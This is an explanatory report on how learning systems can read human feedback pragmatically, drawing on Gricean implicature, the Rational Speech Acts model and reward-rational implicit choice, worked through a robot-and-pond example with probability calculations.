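# Learning from the literal and pragmatic meanings of human feedback

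## Literal content and intended meaning

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system works out what a person wants from what the person does. People type instructions, rate answers, push a robot's arm aside, demonstrate a task, write a scoring rule or press the off switch. In this report, each such act is a signal, and the system that interprets it is the learner. A signal gives the learner two kinds of evidence. The first is its content, such as the behaviour that an instruction permits and forbids. The second is the fact that the person chose this signal in this situation when they could have done something else. A literal reading uses only the content, while a pragmatic reading also takes into account why the person chose the signal.

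In an example from Jeon, Milli and Dragan's *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), an owner tells a robot, "Do not go into the water," and the robot stays where it is. It has obeyed the words but almost certainly missed the point. The paper explains that an owner who wanted the robot to do nothing would have told it to do nothing. To make the example more specific, suppose that the robot is carrying a parcel and stands on one side of a pond, with a dry path leading round to the other.

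### What a speaker says and what a speaker means

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the standard account of this gap in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He separates what a speaker says from what the speaker means by saying it. What the speaker says is the literal content, which stays close to the conventional meaning of the words. Grice calls anything the speaker means beyond that an implicature. In one of his examples, A asks how a friend is getting on in a new job at a bank. B replies that the friend is doing well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The last remark literally means only that the friend has not been to prison, but B may well mean that he is the sort of person who would steal from the bank.

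Grice argues that hearers can recover such meanings because conversation is a joint effort. Speakers follow what he calls the Cooperative Principle, contributing at each stage what the accepted purpose of the exchange requires. The principle covers more specific maxims, including some about truthfulness and clarity. The two that matter most here are the maxim of quantity, which is to give as much information as the purpose needs and perhaps no more, and the maxim of relation, which is to be relevant. If a stranded driver says "I am out of petrol" and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver can conclude that the passer-by thinks the garage may be open and have petrol to sell, since otherwise the answer would not be relevant.

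The same steps apply to the pond example. A warning about water is relevant only if the robot is about to go somewhere. If the owner had wanted it to stay put, they could have said "Do not move", which is shorter and more informative. So a cooperative owner expects the robot to make the trip and wants it to arrive dry. Grice requires that a hearer be able to work out any conversational implicature by an argument like this, even when people grasp the meaning at once.

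Grice designed the scheme for exchanges of information and noted that it would have to be broadened to cover attempts to direct what others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Implicature* accordingly places orders and questions outside the strict definition of implicature, but says they work in many of the same ways. The owner's order carries an implicature in this wider sense.

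### Cancelling an implicature

A speaker can withdraw an implicature without contradiction. Walczak (2016), in *On explicatures, cancellability and cancellation*, uses the garage example again: "There is a garage round the corner. But it's closed." The second sentence removes the suggestion that the driver can buy petrol there, but the first is still true. The owner at the pond can also say, "Do not go into the water. In fact, do not move at all." But nobody can follow the order "Do not go into the water, and go into the water," because its two parts contradict each other.

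Literal content comes from the words alone, while an implicature also depends on the assumption that the speaker is following the Cooperative Principle, which a speaker can always opt out of. Context can cancel an implicature too. If the owner says the same words while reading out a list of household dangers, the owner implies nothing about a trip round the pond. As Walczak notes, cancellability is evidence of an implicature but not proof, because loose uses of ordinary words can also be cancelled. For example, people who know that Macbeth was hallucinating can still say that he saw Banquo.

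A learner should therefore keep the ban on water but be ready to give up the permission to travel if the owner's next sentence contradicts it.

Grice's reasoning also predicts implications that speakers don't intend. "Some athletes smoke" normally conveys that not all do, because the speaker could have made the stronger claim and didn't. But "several athletes smoke" and "13% of athletes smoke" are also stronger claims, and nobody takes the speaker to be denying those. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this overgeneration as an unsolved problem. The pond example has the same problem if there are flower beds beside the path. The owner could have said "Do not go into the water or the flower beds," so by Grice's reasoning the shorter order would permit the robot to trample the flowers, but the owner may not have thought about them. The inference is only as reliable as the learner's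 idea of which alternatives the speaker had in mind.

Another objection is to the assumption that speaker and listener share goals. For example, suppose a man is on trial for robbing a bank, and the prosecutor asks if he went there that day. He may reply that he took his mother to hospital, which is true, in the hope that the jury will wrongly conclude he never went to the bank. A robot's owner has far less reason to mislead it, but may still be hurried, vague or mistaken.

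### Signals without words

Grice saw talk as one kind of purposive behaviour. If you are helping me mend a car and I need four screws, I expect you to hand me four, not two or six. We can therefore draw the same sort of inference from actions as from sentences, and Jeon and colleagues apply it to many signals.

Suppose the owner presses the off switch as the robot rolls towards the bank. The literal content of the signal is that the robot stops. But since the owner could have left the switch alone, they must have preferred a stationary robot to whatever was about to happen. The robot can learn from this preference that its planned route was bad. If it registers only the stop, it may head for the bank again tomorrow.

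Jeon and colleagues point to experiments showing that people praise and punish a learner according to how well it did compared with what they expected. An owner who has seen the robot keep dry might then give a thumbs-down to the same splash that gets a thumbs-up from an owner who expected it to sink. A naive system would treat the thumbs-down as just a low score.

Demonstrations work this way too. Someone who shows the robot a route around the pond may just be walking to the other side, or may have chosen it to make the rule about water obvious.

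The owner who lunges for the off switch reveals information without trying to teach anyone. Jeon and colleagues describe such information as leaked rather than purposely communicated. Grice's implicatures require a speaker who intends the hearer to understand, or is at least willing to let them, but when reward-learning researchers read a signal pragmatically, they require only that the person had a reason for choosing it.

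### Putting numbers on the inference

Making this reasoning computable takes a few tools. The first is the reward function, a rule that gives each possible behaviour a number for how much the person wants it. The robot at the pond has two hypotheses about its owner's reward function. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Behaviour | Owner wants the parcel delivered dry | Owner wants the robot to stay put |
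|---|---|---|
| Stay still | 0 | 1 |
| Take the path round | 1 | −1 |
| Wade across | −1 | −1 |

Bayes' rule tells the learner how to revise its beliefs when a signal arrives:

P(hypothesis | signal) = P(signal | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis) / P(signal)

The robot starts with even odds on the two hypotheses. Read literally, "Do not go into the water" leaves those odds unchanged, since neither kind of owner wants the robot to wade. The path round then has an expected reward of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, and staying still has 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The robot correctly calculates that staying still has the higher expected reward, so it stays where it is.

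On a pragmatic reading, the learner estimates how likely each possible owner was to choose those words. Suppose an owner who wants the delivery would choose them with probability 0.73, and an owner who wants the robot to stay still would choose them with probability only 0.12, because "Do not move" would usually serve better. The probability that the owner wants the delivery is now 0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.12), or about 0.86. The path round has an expected reward of 0.72 and staying still has 0.14, so the robot takes the path round. The choice also depends on prior beliefs: if this owner wants the robot to stay still nine times out of ten, the same sentence raises the probability that the owner wants the delivery from 10% to only about 40%, and the robot should stay.

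### Where the probabilities come from

The figures 0.73 and 0.12 come from a model called Boltzmann-rational choice. It assumes that people tend to pick better options, without always picking the best:

P(option) = exp(β × value of option) / sum of exp(β × value) over all the options

Here the owner has two options, "Do not go into the water" and "Do not move". Suppose the owner expects the robot to pick at random among the behaviours that the words allow. "Do not go into the water" allows the robot to stay still or take the path, so it is worth 0.5 to an owner who wants the delivery and 0 to one who wants stillness. "Do not move" is worth 0 to the first owner and 1 to the second. Setting β to 2 gives the two probabilities above. A fuller model would let the robot and the owner each reason about how the other reasons, and would specify more carefully which options the owner had and what behaviour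 each one refers to.

The number β (beta) stands for how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and as it grows without limit they always choose the best. It also controls how much the learner reads into a signal:

| β | Chance of the warning if the owner wants delivery | Chance of the warning if the owner wants stillness | Learner's resulting belief in delivery |
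|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

Jeon and colleagues justify this formula by deriving it as the least committal (maximum-entropy) model of a person whose choices fall, on average, within a fixed margin of the best. It is still an idealisation, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every option exactly, which, as *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes, leaves out much of what limits real people.

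Researchers often set β to 1 or another convenient constant. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in simulations that underestimating β did much less harm than overestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side. When a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function shrinks exponentially as the learner's assumed β rises, so a learner that overestimates β grows confident in the wrong reward function.

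Training language models on human ratings relies on the same model, in which the probability that a rater prefers one answer to another is a logistic function of β times the difference in reward. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) lowered β for individual ratings that a language model judged likely to reflect a cognitive bias. They used a small set of questions designed to trigger such biases, and made three in four training labels favour the biased answer. The trained model answered correctly 9.9% of the time with a fixed β and 54.6% of the time with an adjusted β. This suggests that how far to trust feedback can depend on the particular piece of feedback as well as on the person giving it.

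### More information, more assumptions

The pragmatic robot went ahead with the delivery because it assumed that its owner had considered saying "Do not move", had foreseen how the robot would interpret each instruction, and had chosen between them with some care. Suppose instead that this owner says "Do not go into the water" whenever the robot is near the pond. The sentence then carries no information about whether the owner wants the delivery. A learner that assumes a β of 4 will still be 98% sure that the owner wants it, and if the owner wants the robot to stay still half the time, the learner will be wrong half the time. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) make the general point in *How to talk so AI will learn* that a listener with a wrong model of the speaker will draw wrong inferences.

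How people give instructions also depends on what they expect of the listener. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people specify long projects, described AI as a "literal executor" and felt that it needed detailed, prescriptive instructions, while they gave human colleagues looser guidance and trusted them to fill the gaps. An owner who thinks this way will try to list every hazard for the robot. If the owner doesn't mention the flower beds, that is stronger evidence that the flower beds don't matter than the same omission would be in a remark to a neighbour. The learner therefore has to know what kind of listener the person thinks they are addressing.

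Falling back on literal readings can cause problems of its own. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with AI coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary, and the agent could have inferred 52% of the useful later additions from the project itself. In the paper's running example, a user whose checkout keeps timing out asks for a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so an agent that only follows the instruction would charge those customers twice. Inferring that the module must prevent this goes beyond implicature, since the user had not thought of double charging and cannot have meant to warn against it. But the request is still evidence that the user wants each customer to pay once.

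A robot can learn more from a demonstration if it assumes the person is teaching it, but it can be misled if that assumption is wrong. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that knows it may use the pavement and must learn whether it may also walk on the grass. It watches a person take the pavement. A literal human, who acts well by their own goals, would be equally likely to take either route if the grass were allowed, so a robot that starts from even odds should now put the probability that the grass is off limits at two in three. A pedagogic human, who chooses partly for what the robot will learn, would have crossed the grass to show that it was allowed, so the robot can be certain that it is off limits. But if the grass is allowed and the person is literal, a robot that assumes it is being taught will, half the time, become certain that the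 grass is off limits.

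## How a listener works out what was left unsaid

The robot at the pond compared the sentence it heard with another its owner could have said. In *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012), the psychologists Frank and Goodman turned this kind of comparison into a general method, the Rational Speech Acts model. It replaces Grice's separate maxims with the single assumption that speakers tend to choose the words that will help their listener most.

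### The model in three steps

The model needs a list of possible states of the world, a list of things the speaker could say, and a record of which words are true in which states. *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016) sets out the calculation in three steps. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results at each step still need scaling to add up to one.

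Literal listener: P_lit(state | words) ∝ P(state) if the words are true in that state, and 0 if they are false

Speaker: P_S(words | state) ∝ exp(β × utility), where utility = log P_lit(state | words) − cost of the words

Pragmatic listener: P_L(state | words) ∝ P_S(words | state) × P(state)

The literal listener exists only in the speaker's imagination. It rules out whatever the words contradict and otherwise keeps its prior beliefs. The speaker knows the true state and prefers words that would make this listener more confident of it. If using words carries no penalty, the speaker's utility is zero when the literal listener would be certain of the truth, and it falls as doubt grows. The utility of false words is minus infinity, so the speaker never uses them. The speaker chooses words with the Boltzmann-rational formula from the pond example, using the same β. The pragmatic listener then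 uses Bayes' rule to infer which state probably led the speaker to choose those words.

### Which blue object?

Suppose a speaker and a listener can both see a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may use one word: "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". The speaker says "blue".

If all three objects are equally likely, words take no effort to produce and β is 1, the speaker's rule simplifies because exp(log x) = x. The speaker then chooses each true word in proportion to the literal listener's chance of picking the right object. For the blue circle, "blue" scores 1/2 and "circle" scores 1. Dividing each score by their total of 3/2 gives probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The table shows every pairing of a word with an object it fits.

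| Word | Object | Literal listener: chance of the object, given the word | Speaker: chance of the word, given the object | Pragmatic listener: chance of the object, given the word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "blue" | blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| "blue" | blue circle | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| "square" | blue square | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.6 |
| "square" | green square | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0.4 |
| "circle" | blue circle | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |
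| "green" | green square | 1 | 2/3 | 1 |

The 0.6 comes from dividing 1/2 by the sum of 1/2 and 1/3. A speaker who meant the circle would probably have used the better word available, while a speaker who meant the blue square had no better word than "blue". *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) works through the same case and reaches the same figures.

The preference of 0.6 to 0.4 is mild because a speaker with a β of 1 still calls the circle "blue" a third of the time. The probability that the listener gives the blue square rises to 0.71 with a β of 2, and to 0.89 with a β of 4. Prior beliefs can outweigh this inference. If both people knew that the speaker was twice as likely to talk about the circle as about either square, the listener with a β of 1 should favor the circle, with a probability of 0.67.

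### Some but not all

The same steps quantify the inference from "some" to "not all", which linguists call a scalar implicature. Suppose somebody says, "Some of the letters had cheques inside." Literally, "some" is true whether or not all of them did, while "all" is true only if every letter had a cheque.

This example uses even prior odds and a β of 1. A speaker who found cheques in only some letters has to say "some". A speaker who found them in every letter says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3. A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives "not all" a probability of 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.75.

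This reasoning assumes that the speaker has opened every letter. Someone who has opened two letters out of three can't safely say "all", so a listener learns less from their "some". The model accounts for this by averaging the speaker's utility over the states the speaker thinks possible. Goodman and Frank describe an experiment by Noah Goodman and Andreas Stuhlmüller that varied whether the speaker had opened all the letters. Participants' interpretations changed with the speaker's knowledge, as the model predicted.

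### More rounds of reasoning

A speaker could plan for the pragmatic listener instead of the literal one, another listener could allow for that, and so on. *Optimal Cooperative Inference* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2017) calls the endpoint of this process cooperative inference and shows that, with even priors and a β of 1, the process amounts to repeatedly rescaling a table. The table has a row for each word and a column for each meaning, with a 1 where the word fits the meaning and a 0 where it doesn't. Scaling each row to add up to 1 gives a listener, and then scaling each column the same way gives a speaker who plans for that listener.

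Yang and colleagues' worked example has the same table as "some" and "all". The listener's confidence that "some" means "not all" is 1/2 in the first round, 3/4 in the second and 5/6 in the third. In round k it is 1 − 1/(2k), so it approaches certainty as k grows. The listener's chance of recovering the intended meaning, averaged over the two meanings, starts at 2/3 and approaches 1.

More rounds don't always make the listener certain. In the game with the coloured shapes, the listener's belief in the blue square rises from 0.6 to 0.64 to 0.65 and levels off at two thirds. There are four words for three objects, so a speaker with a β of 1 keeps using both words for the circle. With a β of 2, repeated rounds lead to certainty.

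Yang and colleagues showed that the process converges for square tables, which have as many words as meanings, if every word can be paired with a different meaning that it fits. Communication becomes perfect exactly when there is only one such pairing, as there is for "some" and "all". Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, extended the convergence result to tables of any shape, provided that every word fits some meaning and every meaning has some word. They also showed that small changes to the table lead to small changes in the outcome. In one of their examples, raising an entry from 1 to 1.5 moved the final probabilities by at most 0.034, while putting 0.5 in an empty cell moved them by up to 0.155. Being wrong about whether a word can have a meaning at all may therefore distort the outcome more than being wrong about how well it fits.

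If a table allows several complete pairings, each is a possible convention. Suppose two gestures, a wave and a raised palm, can each mean "come here" or "stop". Using the wave for "come here" and the palm for "stop" works perfectly, but so does the reverse. Zaslavsky, Hu and Levy (2020), in *A Rate-Distortion view of human pragmatic reasoning*, proved that any one-to-one code is optimal for β of 1 or more if every utterance can apply to every meaning to some degree, there are as many utterances as meanings, the meanings are equally likely, and the utterances take equal effort to produce. Because these codes are equally good, two people have to arrive at the same one from the same starting associations.

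Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, showed that a high value of the parameter corresponding to β, which means treating the other person as very precise, exaggerates small differences in those associations. If the speaker slightly favours one gesture code and the listener slightly favours the other, both end up confident in codes that don't match, and communication fails completely in the limit. In their simulations with a β of 1, however, fully repeated reasoning was more robust to errors in the shared table than a single round was.

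Zaslavsky and colleagues proved that each round does not necessarily make communication more effective, although people often assume it does. Each round increases the sum of two quantities, the speaker's expected utility multiplied by β and a measure of how random the speaker's word choices are. When β is below 1, this sum can rise through greater randomness even as expected utility falls. In a simulation with three meanings and three utterances, expected utility rose over the rounds when β was 1.2 and fell when it was 0.9.

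### Speakers who inform and speakers who guide

The speaker in the basic model wants the listener to believe the truth. The owner at the pond instead valued each sentence by what the robot would do after hearing it. These aims can lead the listener to different conclusions, but at the pond the conclusions are similar. With a β of 2, the robot would infer a 0.83 probability that the owner wants the delivery if the owner were trying to inform it, and 0.86 if the owner were trying to guide its actions.

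One difference is that when the speaker wants a reward, a larger reward makes the listener more confident about what the speaker meant. Suppose a speaker who uses only true words and has a β of 1 wants the listener to fetch one of the coloured shapes, and gains a reward if it brings the right one. After hearing "blue", the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.57 if the reward is 1, 0.81 if it is 4 and 0.99 if it is 10. With a reward of 10, the speaker would hardly ever risk calling the circle "blue". If the speaker only wants to inform, the probability stays at 0.6 whatever the object is worth.

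The two speakers also leave out different things. A cook who needs one red apple asks whether there are any in the bowl and is told, "Some of them are red." An informing speaker who knew that all were red would usually have said so. With even prior odds, the chance that all are red falls to 1/4 if β is 1 and to 0.06 if β is 4. But a speaker who only wants the cook to find an apple has no reason to prefer "all" to "some", since the cook will go to the bowl either way. The chance that all are red is then 1/3, whatever the value of β. Goodman and Frank get the same effect with an informing speaker by counting only information about the current topic, which here is whether there is a red apple in the bowl.

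Finally, a speaker who guides may say something false. A parent who says "It's freezing out there" on a mild day may get a child to put on a coat. The basic informing speaker can't say false things, but one with a narrower topic can. In Goodman and Frank's example, somebody says that an electric kettle cost $1,000. A listener who thinks this price very unlikely can conclude that the speaker is expressing annoyance about the price rather than reporting it.

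To draw that conclusion, the listener has to infer the speaker's aim along with the facts. Goodman and Frank add a variable for the type of speaker:

P_L(state, type | words) ∝ P_S(words | state, type) × P(type) × P(state)

A learner can use the same formula when it doesn't know whether an instruction is meant to describe the person's wishes or just to get the next action right.

### What people do in reference games

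Frank and Goodman tested their model on 745 people recruited online, each of whom completed one trial. Participants saw three objects that varied in two features, such as colour and shape, and split a 100-unit bet among the possible answers (*Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, 2012). One group of 206 bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another 263 heard a word and bet on which object the speaker meant. The remaining 276 did the same with a word they didn't know, which gave an estimate of how likely each object was to come up in the first place, which psychologists call salience.

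The model's predictions correlated with the speakers' bets at 0.98 and with the listeners' bets at 0.99. The listener correlation fell to 0.87 when Frank and Goodman removed cases where the model predicted a bet of 0 or 100.

These correlations are weaker evidence for pragmatic listening than they look. Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, pointed out that in about a third of the trials the word fitted only one object, and in about 40% reasoning could not determine which object was meant. Only about 17% were like the "blue" example, where pragmatic reasoning favours one object. The pragmatic listener should be compared with a listener who has the same prior beliefs but interprets words literally. In three experiments, Sikos and colleagues found that this simpler listener predicted people's choices as well as the pragmatic one did.

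Their paper also reproduces results from a replication that used only the informative kind of trial. The objects were a green circle, a green square and a blue circle, and the pragmatic choice was always the green circle. In the salience task, 12% chose the green circle, 30% the green square and 58% the blue circle. After hearing "green", 64% chose the green circle, but after "circle" 35% did. Sikos and colleagues attribute the second result to salience. But a literal listener with these salience figures would choose the green circle 29% of the time after "green" and 17% after "circle", and Frank and Goodman's original model, in which the speaker ignores salience, predicts 38% and 24%. People chose the green circle more often than either model predicts after both words. Perhaps they reasoned more pragmatically than the model allows, or perhaps their guesses about an unknown word are a poor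 measure of what they expect speakers to mention.

### How deeply people reason

Scalar implicatures can't settle whether listeners imagine a helpful speaker, because a listener who imagines somebody choosing true words at random also draws them. Such a speaker always says "some" when only some letters have cheques, and says it half the time when all do. "Blue" is a harder test, because two words fit each of the blue objects. With a β of 1 and even priors, the probabilities of the pragmatic interpretation are:

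| Listener | "Some" means "not all" | "Blue" means the blue square |
|---|---|---|
| Interprets words literally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Imagines a speaker who picks true words at random | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Imagines a speaker who tries to be informative | 0.75 | 0.60 |

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, used this contrast to study individuals. According to *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* (Duff, Mayn and Demberg, 2026), 51 participants each played 66 rounds, including 12 simple and 12 harder ones, and chose the pragmatic answer in 77% of the simple rounds and 57% of the harder ones. In Franke and Degen's best model, a given person had about a 30% chance of being a literal listener, a 56% chance of imagining a random speaker, and a 14% chance of imagining an informative one.

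One reply is that the Rational Speech Acts model describes which conclusions are reasonable, and people may reach them without working through the steps. Duff and colleagues propose another, that people start with a low-effort strategy and switch to a more demanding one if experience gives them a reason to. Their simulation of this process reproduced the differences between individuals. In a follow-up experiment, participants who persisted longer in looking for new strategies gave more pragmatic answers, although some of the data didn't match the simulation's exact predictions. Mayn and Demberg (2026) found in *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* that logical reasoning ability also helps, so a low score in these games may partly reflect the difficulty of the puzzle.

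The depth of reasoning is also hard to infer from the data. Zaslavsky and colleagues fitted the standard model to data from an earlier reference game and got the best match, a correlation of 0.98, after one round of reasoning. A slightly different model, without the bonus for random word choice, reached 0.97 but needed five rounds.

For a machine that interprets people, though, the speaker's half of the model matters more than the listener's, because the machine can do the recursive reasoning itself if people choose their words informatively. The evidence about speakers is also better, since Sikos and colleagues agree that participants playing the speaker were informative. But those tasks allowed only a few words. Goodman and Frank note that people who can speak freely often say more than the model requires, such as "glasses and no hat" when "glasses" should be enough, perhaps because they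 aren't sure the listener will draw the inference.

### Who chooses the alternatives?

That habit shows that the model depends on its list of possible utterances, which the researcher normally writes. According to a Stanford course handout, the model's limitations include needing word meanings to be specified by hand and having to reason about all possible utterances.

The choice of list can reverse the listener's conclusion. Suppose we add the phrase "blue square" to the four words in the coloured-shapes game. A speaker who means the blue square now has a phrase that fits only that shape, and says plain "blue" only a quarter of the time. The listener's belief that "blue" means the blue square falls from 0.6 to 0.43, so the blue circle becomes the better guess. If we also add "blue circle" and "green square", that belief rises to 0.56.

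Goodman and Frank's model can reduce this problem by subtracting utility for longer or harder phrases. If it subtracts 2 more units for "blue square" than for a single word, the belief is 0.57 even without the other two phrases. There is some evidence that people make similar adjustments. Goodman and Frank report experiments in which listeners took account of how much money a message cost the speaker, in one case, and how long it took to type on a slow on-screen keyboard, in another. They also suggest using rules of grammar to limit the alternatives, but they list how people arrive at the alternatives as an unsolved question.

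Research on children suggests that the list of alternatives matters to human listeners too. In one experiment that Goodman and Frank describe, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. Yet three-year-olds show signs of drawing similar inferences in games where the alternatives are objects they can see. Since the younger children seem able to do the reasoning, the five-year-olds may have accepted the sentence because they didn't think of "all" as something the speaker could have said.

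## Treating any feedback as a choice among alternatives

A child who doesn't think of "all" as an alternative can't conclude much from somebody's choice of "some". A robot has the same difficulty when a person pushes its arm or presses its off switch, because the action is informative only in comparison with what else the person could have done. Jeon and colleagues built a general method on this comparison, called reward-rational implicit choice. It treats every signal as a choice from a set of options and assumes that people tend to choose the options that lead to behaviour they want. The choice is often implicit because the person isn't shown a list of options.

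### Options and what they refer to

The model needs a choice set, which contains everything the person could have done, and a grounding, which links each option to robot behaviour. The grounding is necessary because a reward function can't score a sentence or a button press directly. Jeon and colleagues represent each behaviour as a trajectory, the sequence of positions and actions that the robot goes through over a fixed period. The person then chooses by the Boltzmann-rational formula:

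P(signal | reward function) = exp(β × reward of the behaviour that the signal refers to) / sum of exp(β × reward of the behaviour) over every option in the choice set

If an option could refer to several trajectories, the formula uses their expected reward. For each reward function, the learner multiplies this likelihood by its prior belief, then rescales the results to get its new (posterior) beliefs, as in the pond example.

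The alternatives enter through the sum in the formula. A signal is evidence for the reward functions under which it was clearly better than the other options. As β approaches infinity, each signal becomes a strict constraint that rules out every reward function under which another option would have been better.

Jeon and colleagues fit a wide range of signals into this scheme, including these:

| Signal | What the person chooses between | What each option refers to |
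|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories on display | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Pressing it or leaving it alone | Staying put from then on, or carrying on as planned |
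| Instruction | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | A random pick from the trajectories that fit the words |
| State of a room | Every state in which people could have left it | A random pick from the past behaviour that could have produced it |

In a comparison, the learner displays the options the person chooses from. For the other kinds of feedback, it has to assume what the options were. The person can then choose from far more options than the learner could display, but the learner may assume the wrong ones.

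The choice set also determines what a robot can learn from feedback. In one of the paper's illustrations, a robot has to cross a room with a rug in it. If a person compares two paths that both end at the goal, and prefers the one around the rug to the one over it, the robot learns only that the person dislikes contact with the rug. If the person demonstrates a path around the rug, the robot also learns that they want it to reach the goal, because they could have demonstrated a path that stopped short. A correction doesn't show this, because the grounding bends the middle of the trajectory and keeps both ends in place.

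A robot can learn about people's preferences from the state of a room, even though nobody arranged the room to inform it. Suppose the people in a house could have walked on either a carpet or a paved path. If the carpet is pristine when the robot arrives, they have probably been avoiding it, so the robot should avoid it too.

For instructions, the scheme is equivalent to the Rational Speech Acts model with a speaker who guides rather than one who informs. The grounding acts as the literal listener, the Boltzmann-rational person is the speaker, and the learner that applies Bayes' rule is the pragmatic listener.

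### What a press of the off switch reveals

Suppose the robot is rolling towards the pond and has two hypotheses about its planned route. Under hypothesis A the route is bad, and continuing is worth −2. Under hypothesis B the route is fine, and continuing is worth +1. Stopping is worth 0 under both. The robot initially considers the hypotheses equally likely and assumes a β of 1. Then its owner presses the off switch.

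P(press | A) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(−2)) = 0.88

P(press | B) = exp(0) / (exp(0) + exp(1)) = 0.27

P(A | press) = 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.27) = 0.77

If the owner had watched and left the switch alone, the probability of A would have fallen to 0.14, but a robot that learns only from presses would not have lowered it.

Suppose the owner could also have steered the robot onto a different path, which is worth +1 under A and 0.5 under B. The chance of a press is then 0.26 under A and 0.19 under B, so a press raises the probability of A to only 0.58.

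| What the owner does | Belief in A if the owner can only press or wait | Belief in A if the owner can also steer |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "off" | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Waits | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Steers | – | 0.70 |

The press is weaker evidence in the last column because an owner who thought the route was bad had a better option than stopping the robot. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) models the off switch as a choice between halting and doing nothing. That is reasonable if the switch is the person's only control, but it overstates what the robot can learn when the person has other options, as the owner does here.

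### Choosing which type of feedback to give

Jeon and colleagues call a person's choice of feedback type a meta-choice. In their model, the person first chooses a type, such as corrections or the off switch, and then a particular signal of that type. Each stage has its own β, and the first stage's β measures how carefully the person weighs the types by the reward they can expect from using each.

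The first-stage β can reverse what the robot infers from a press of the off switch. In the pond example, suppose one type of feedback is pressing the switch or leaving it alone, the other is steering, and the second-stage β is 1. If the first-stage β is 0, the owner picks a type at random, and a press raises A to 0.77, the same as if steering weren't available. With a first-stage β of 1, A is 0.57 after a press. With a value of 2, it falls to 0.29, because an owner who disliked the route would very probably have steered. So if the robot assumes a value of 2 but its owner just grabbed the nearest control, it will conclude from a press that its route was probably fine.

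Jeon and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated person watching a robot cross a grid with lava in it. The person could correct the robot's path or switch it off. In one layout, switching off was better because every correction led through lava, while in another it was better to correct. In both layouts, a robot that took account of the type of feedback the person hadn't used ruled out more reward functions than one that ignored it. It treated being switched off as stronger evidence that lava was bad, and a correction as stronger evidence that reaching the goal mattered, since the person could have switched it off instead. It also lost less reward in new layouts, and its advantage over the other robot grew with the first-stage β.

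The simulated person followed the same model that the robot used, which favours the method. Jeon and colleagues also tested a robot that had the wrong first-stage β. The error did little harm when the person chose between feedback types at least moderately carefully. But when the person chose at random, a robot that assumed the choice was not random formed much worse beliefs and lost more reward. Jeon and colleagues advise dropping that assumption for people who are poor at choosing between types.

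People may also choose a type of feedback for reasons unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Jeon and colleagues note that some types take more effort than others. If steering takes the owner effort worth 1 unit in the three-option example, a press raises A to 0.67 instead of 0.58.

Researchers have better data on the related decision of when to intervene. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 3,585 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put blocks into coloured holes. A model using seven features of the arm's motion predicted interventions better than one using only a Boltzmann-rational measure of efficiency. The timing of a correction also helped to identify the intended goal from the first moments of a push, except when the analysis included corrections from the last tenth of the motion. It didn't help once the person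 had let go, because by then the arm was usually close to the goal.

People may intervene even when the robot has done nothing wrong. Earlier work by the same group found that people sometimes made unnecessary corrections when the robot seemed more competent. A learner that treats every intervention as a judgment of its route would misinterpret these corrections.

*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) describes two models trained on 876 of these corrections. The first was based on the assumption that the person thought the robot's behaviour was getting steadily worse until they stepped in, and the second on the assumption that each corrected motion was better than the motion it replaced. Together, the models worked well for inferring the goal and predicting how soon a person would intervene, but they weren't significantly better at either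 task than the first model alone. The moments before a correction may therefore be as informative as the correction itself.

### Combining several signals

A robot in use will receive many signals, often of different types. If they are independent of each other once we know what the person wants, the learner can multiply their likelihoods:

P(all signals | reward function) = P(signal 1 | reward function) × P(signal 2 | reward function) × …

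Each signal has its own choice set, grounding and β. Suppose the owner at the pond, who can only press "off" or wait, presses it, which is 3.3 times as likely under A as under B. That evening the robot displays its planned route and the alternative path, and the owner prefers the alternative, which is 2.5 times as likely under A as under B. Together, in either order, the two signals multiply the odds of A by about 8.3 and raise its probability to 0.89.

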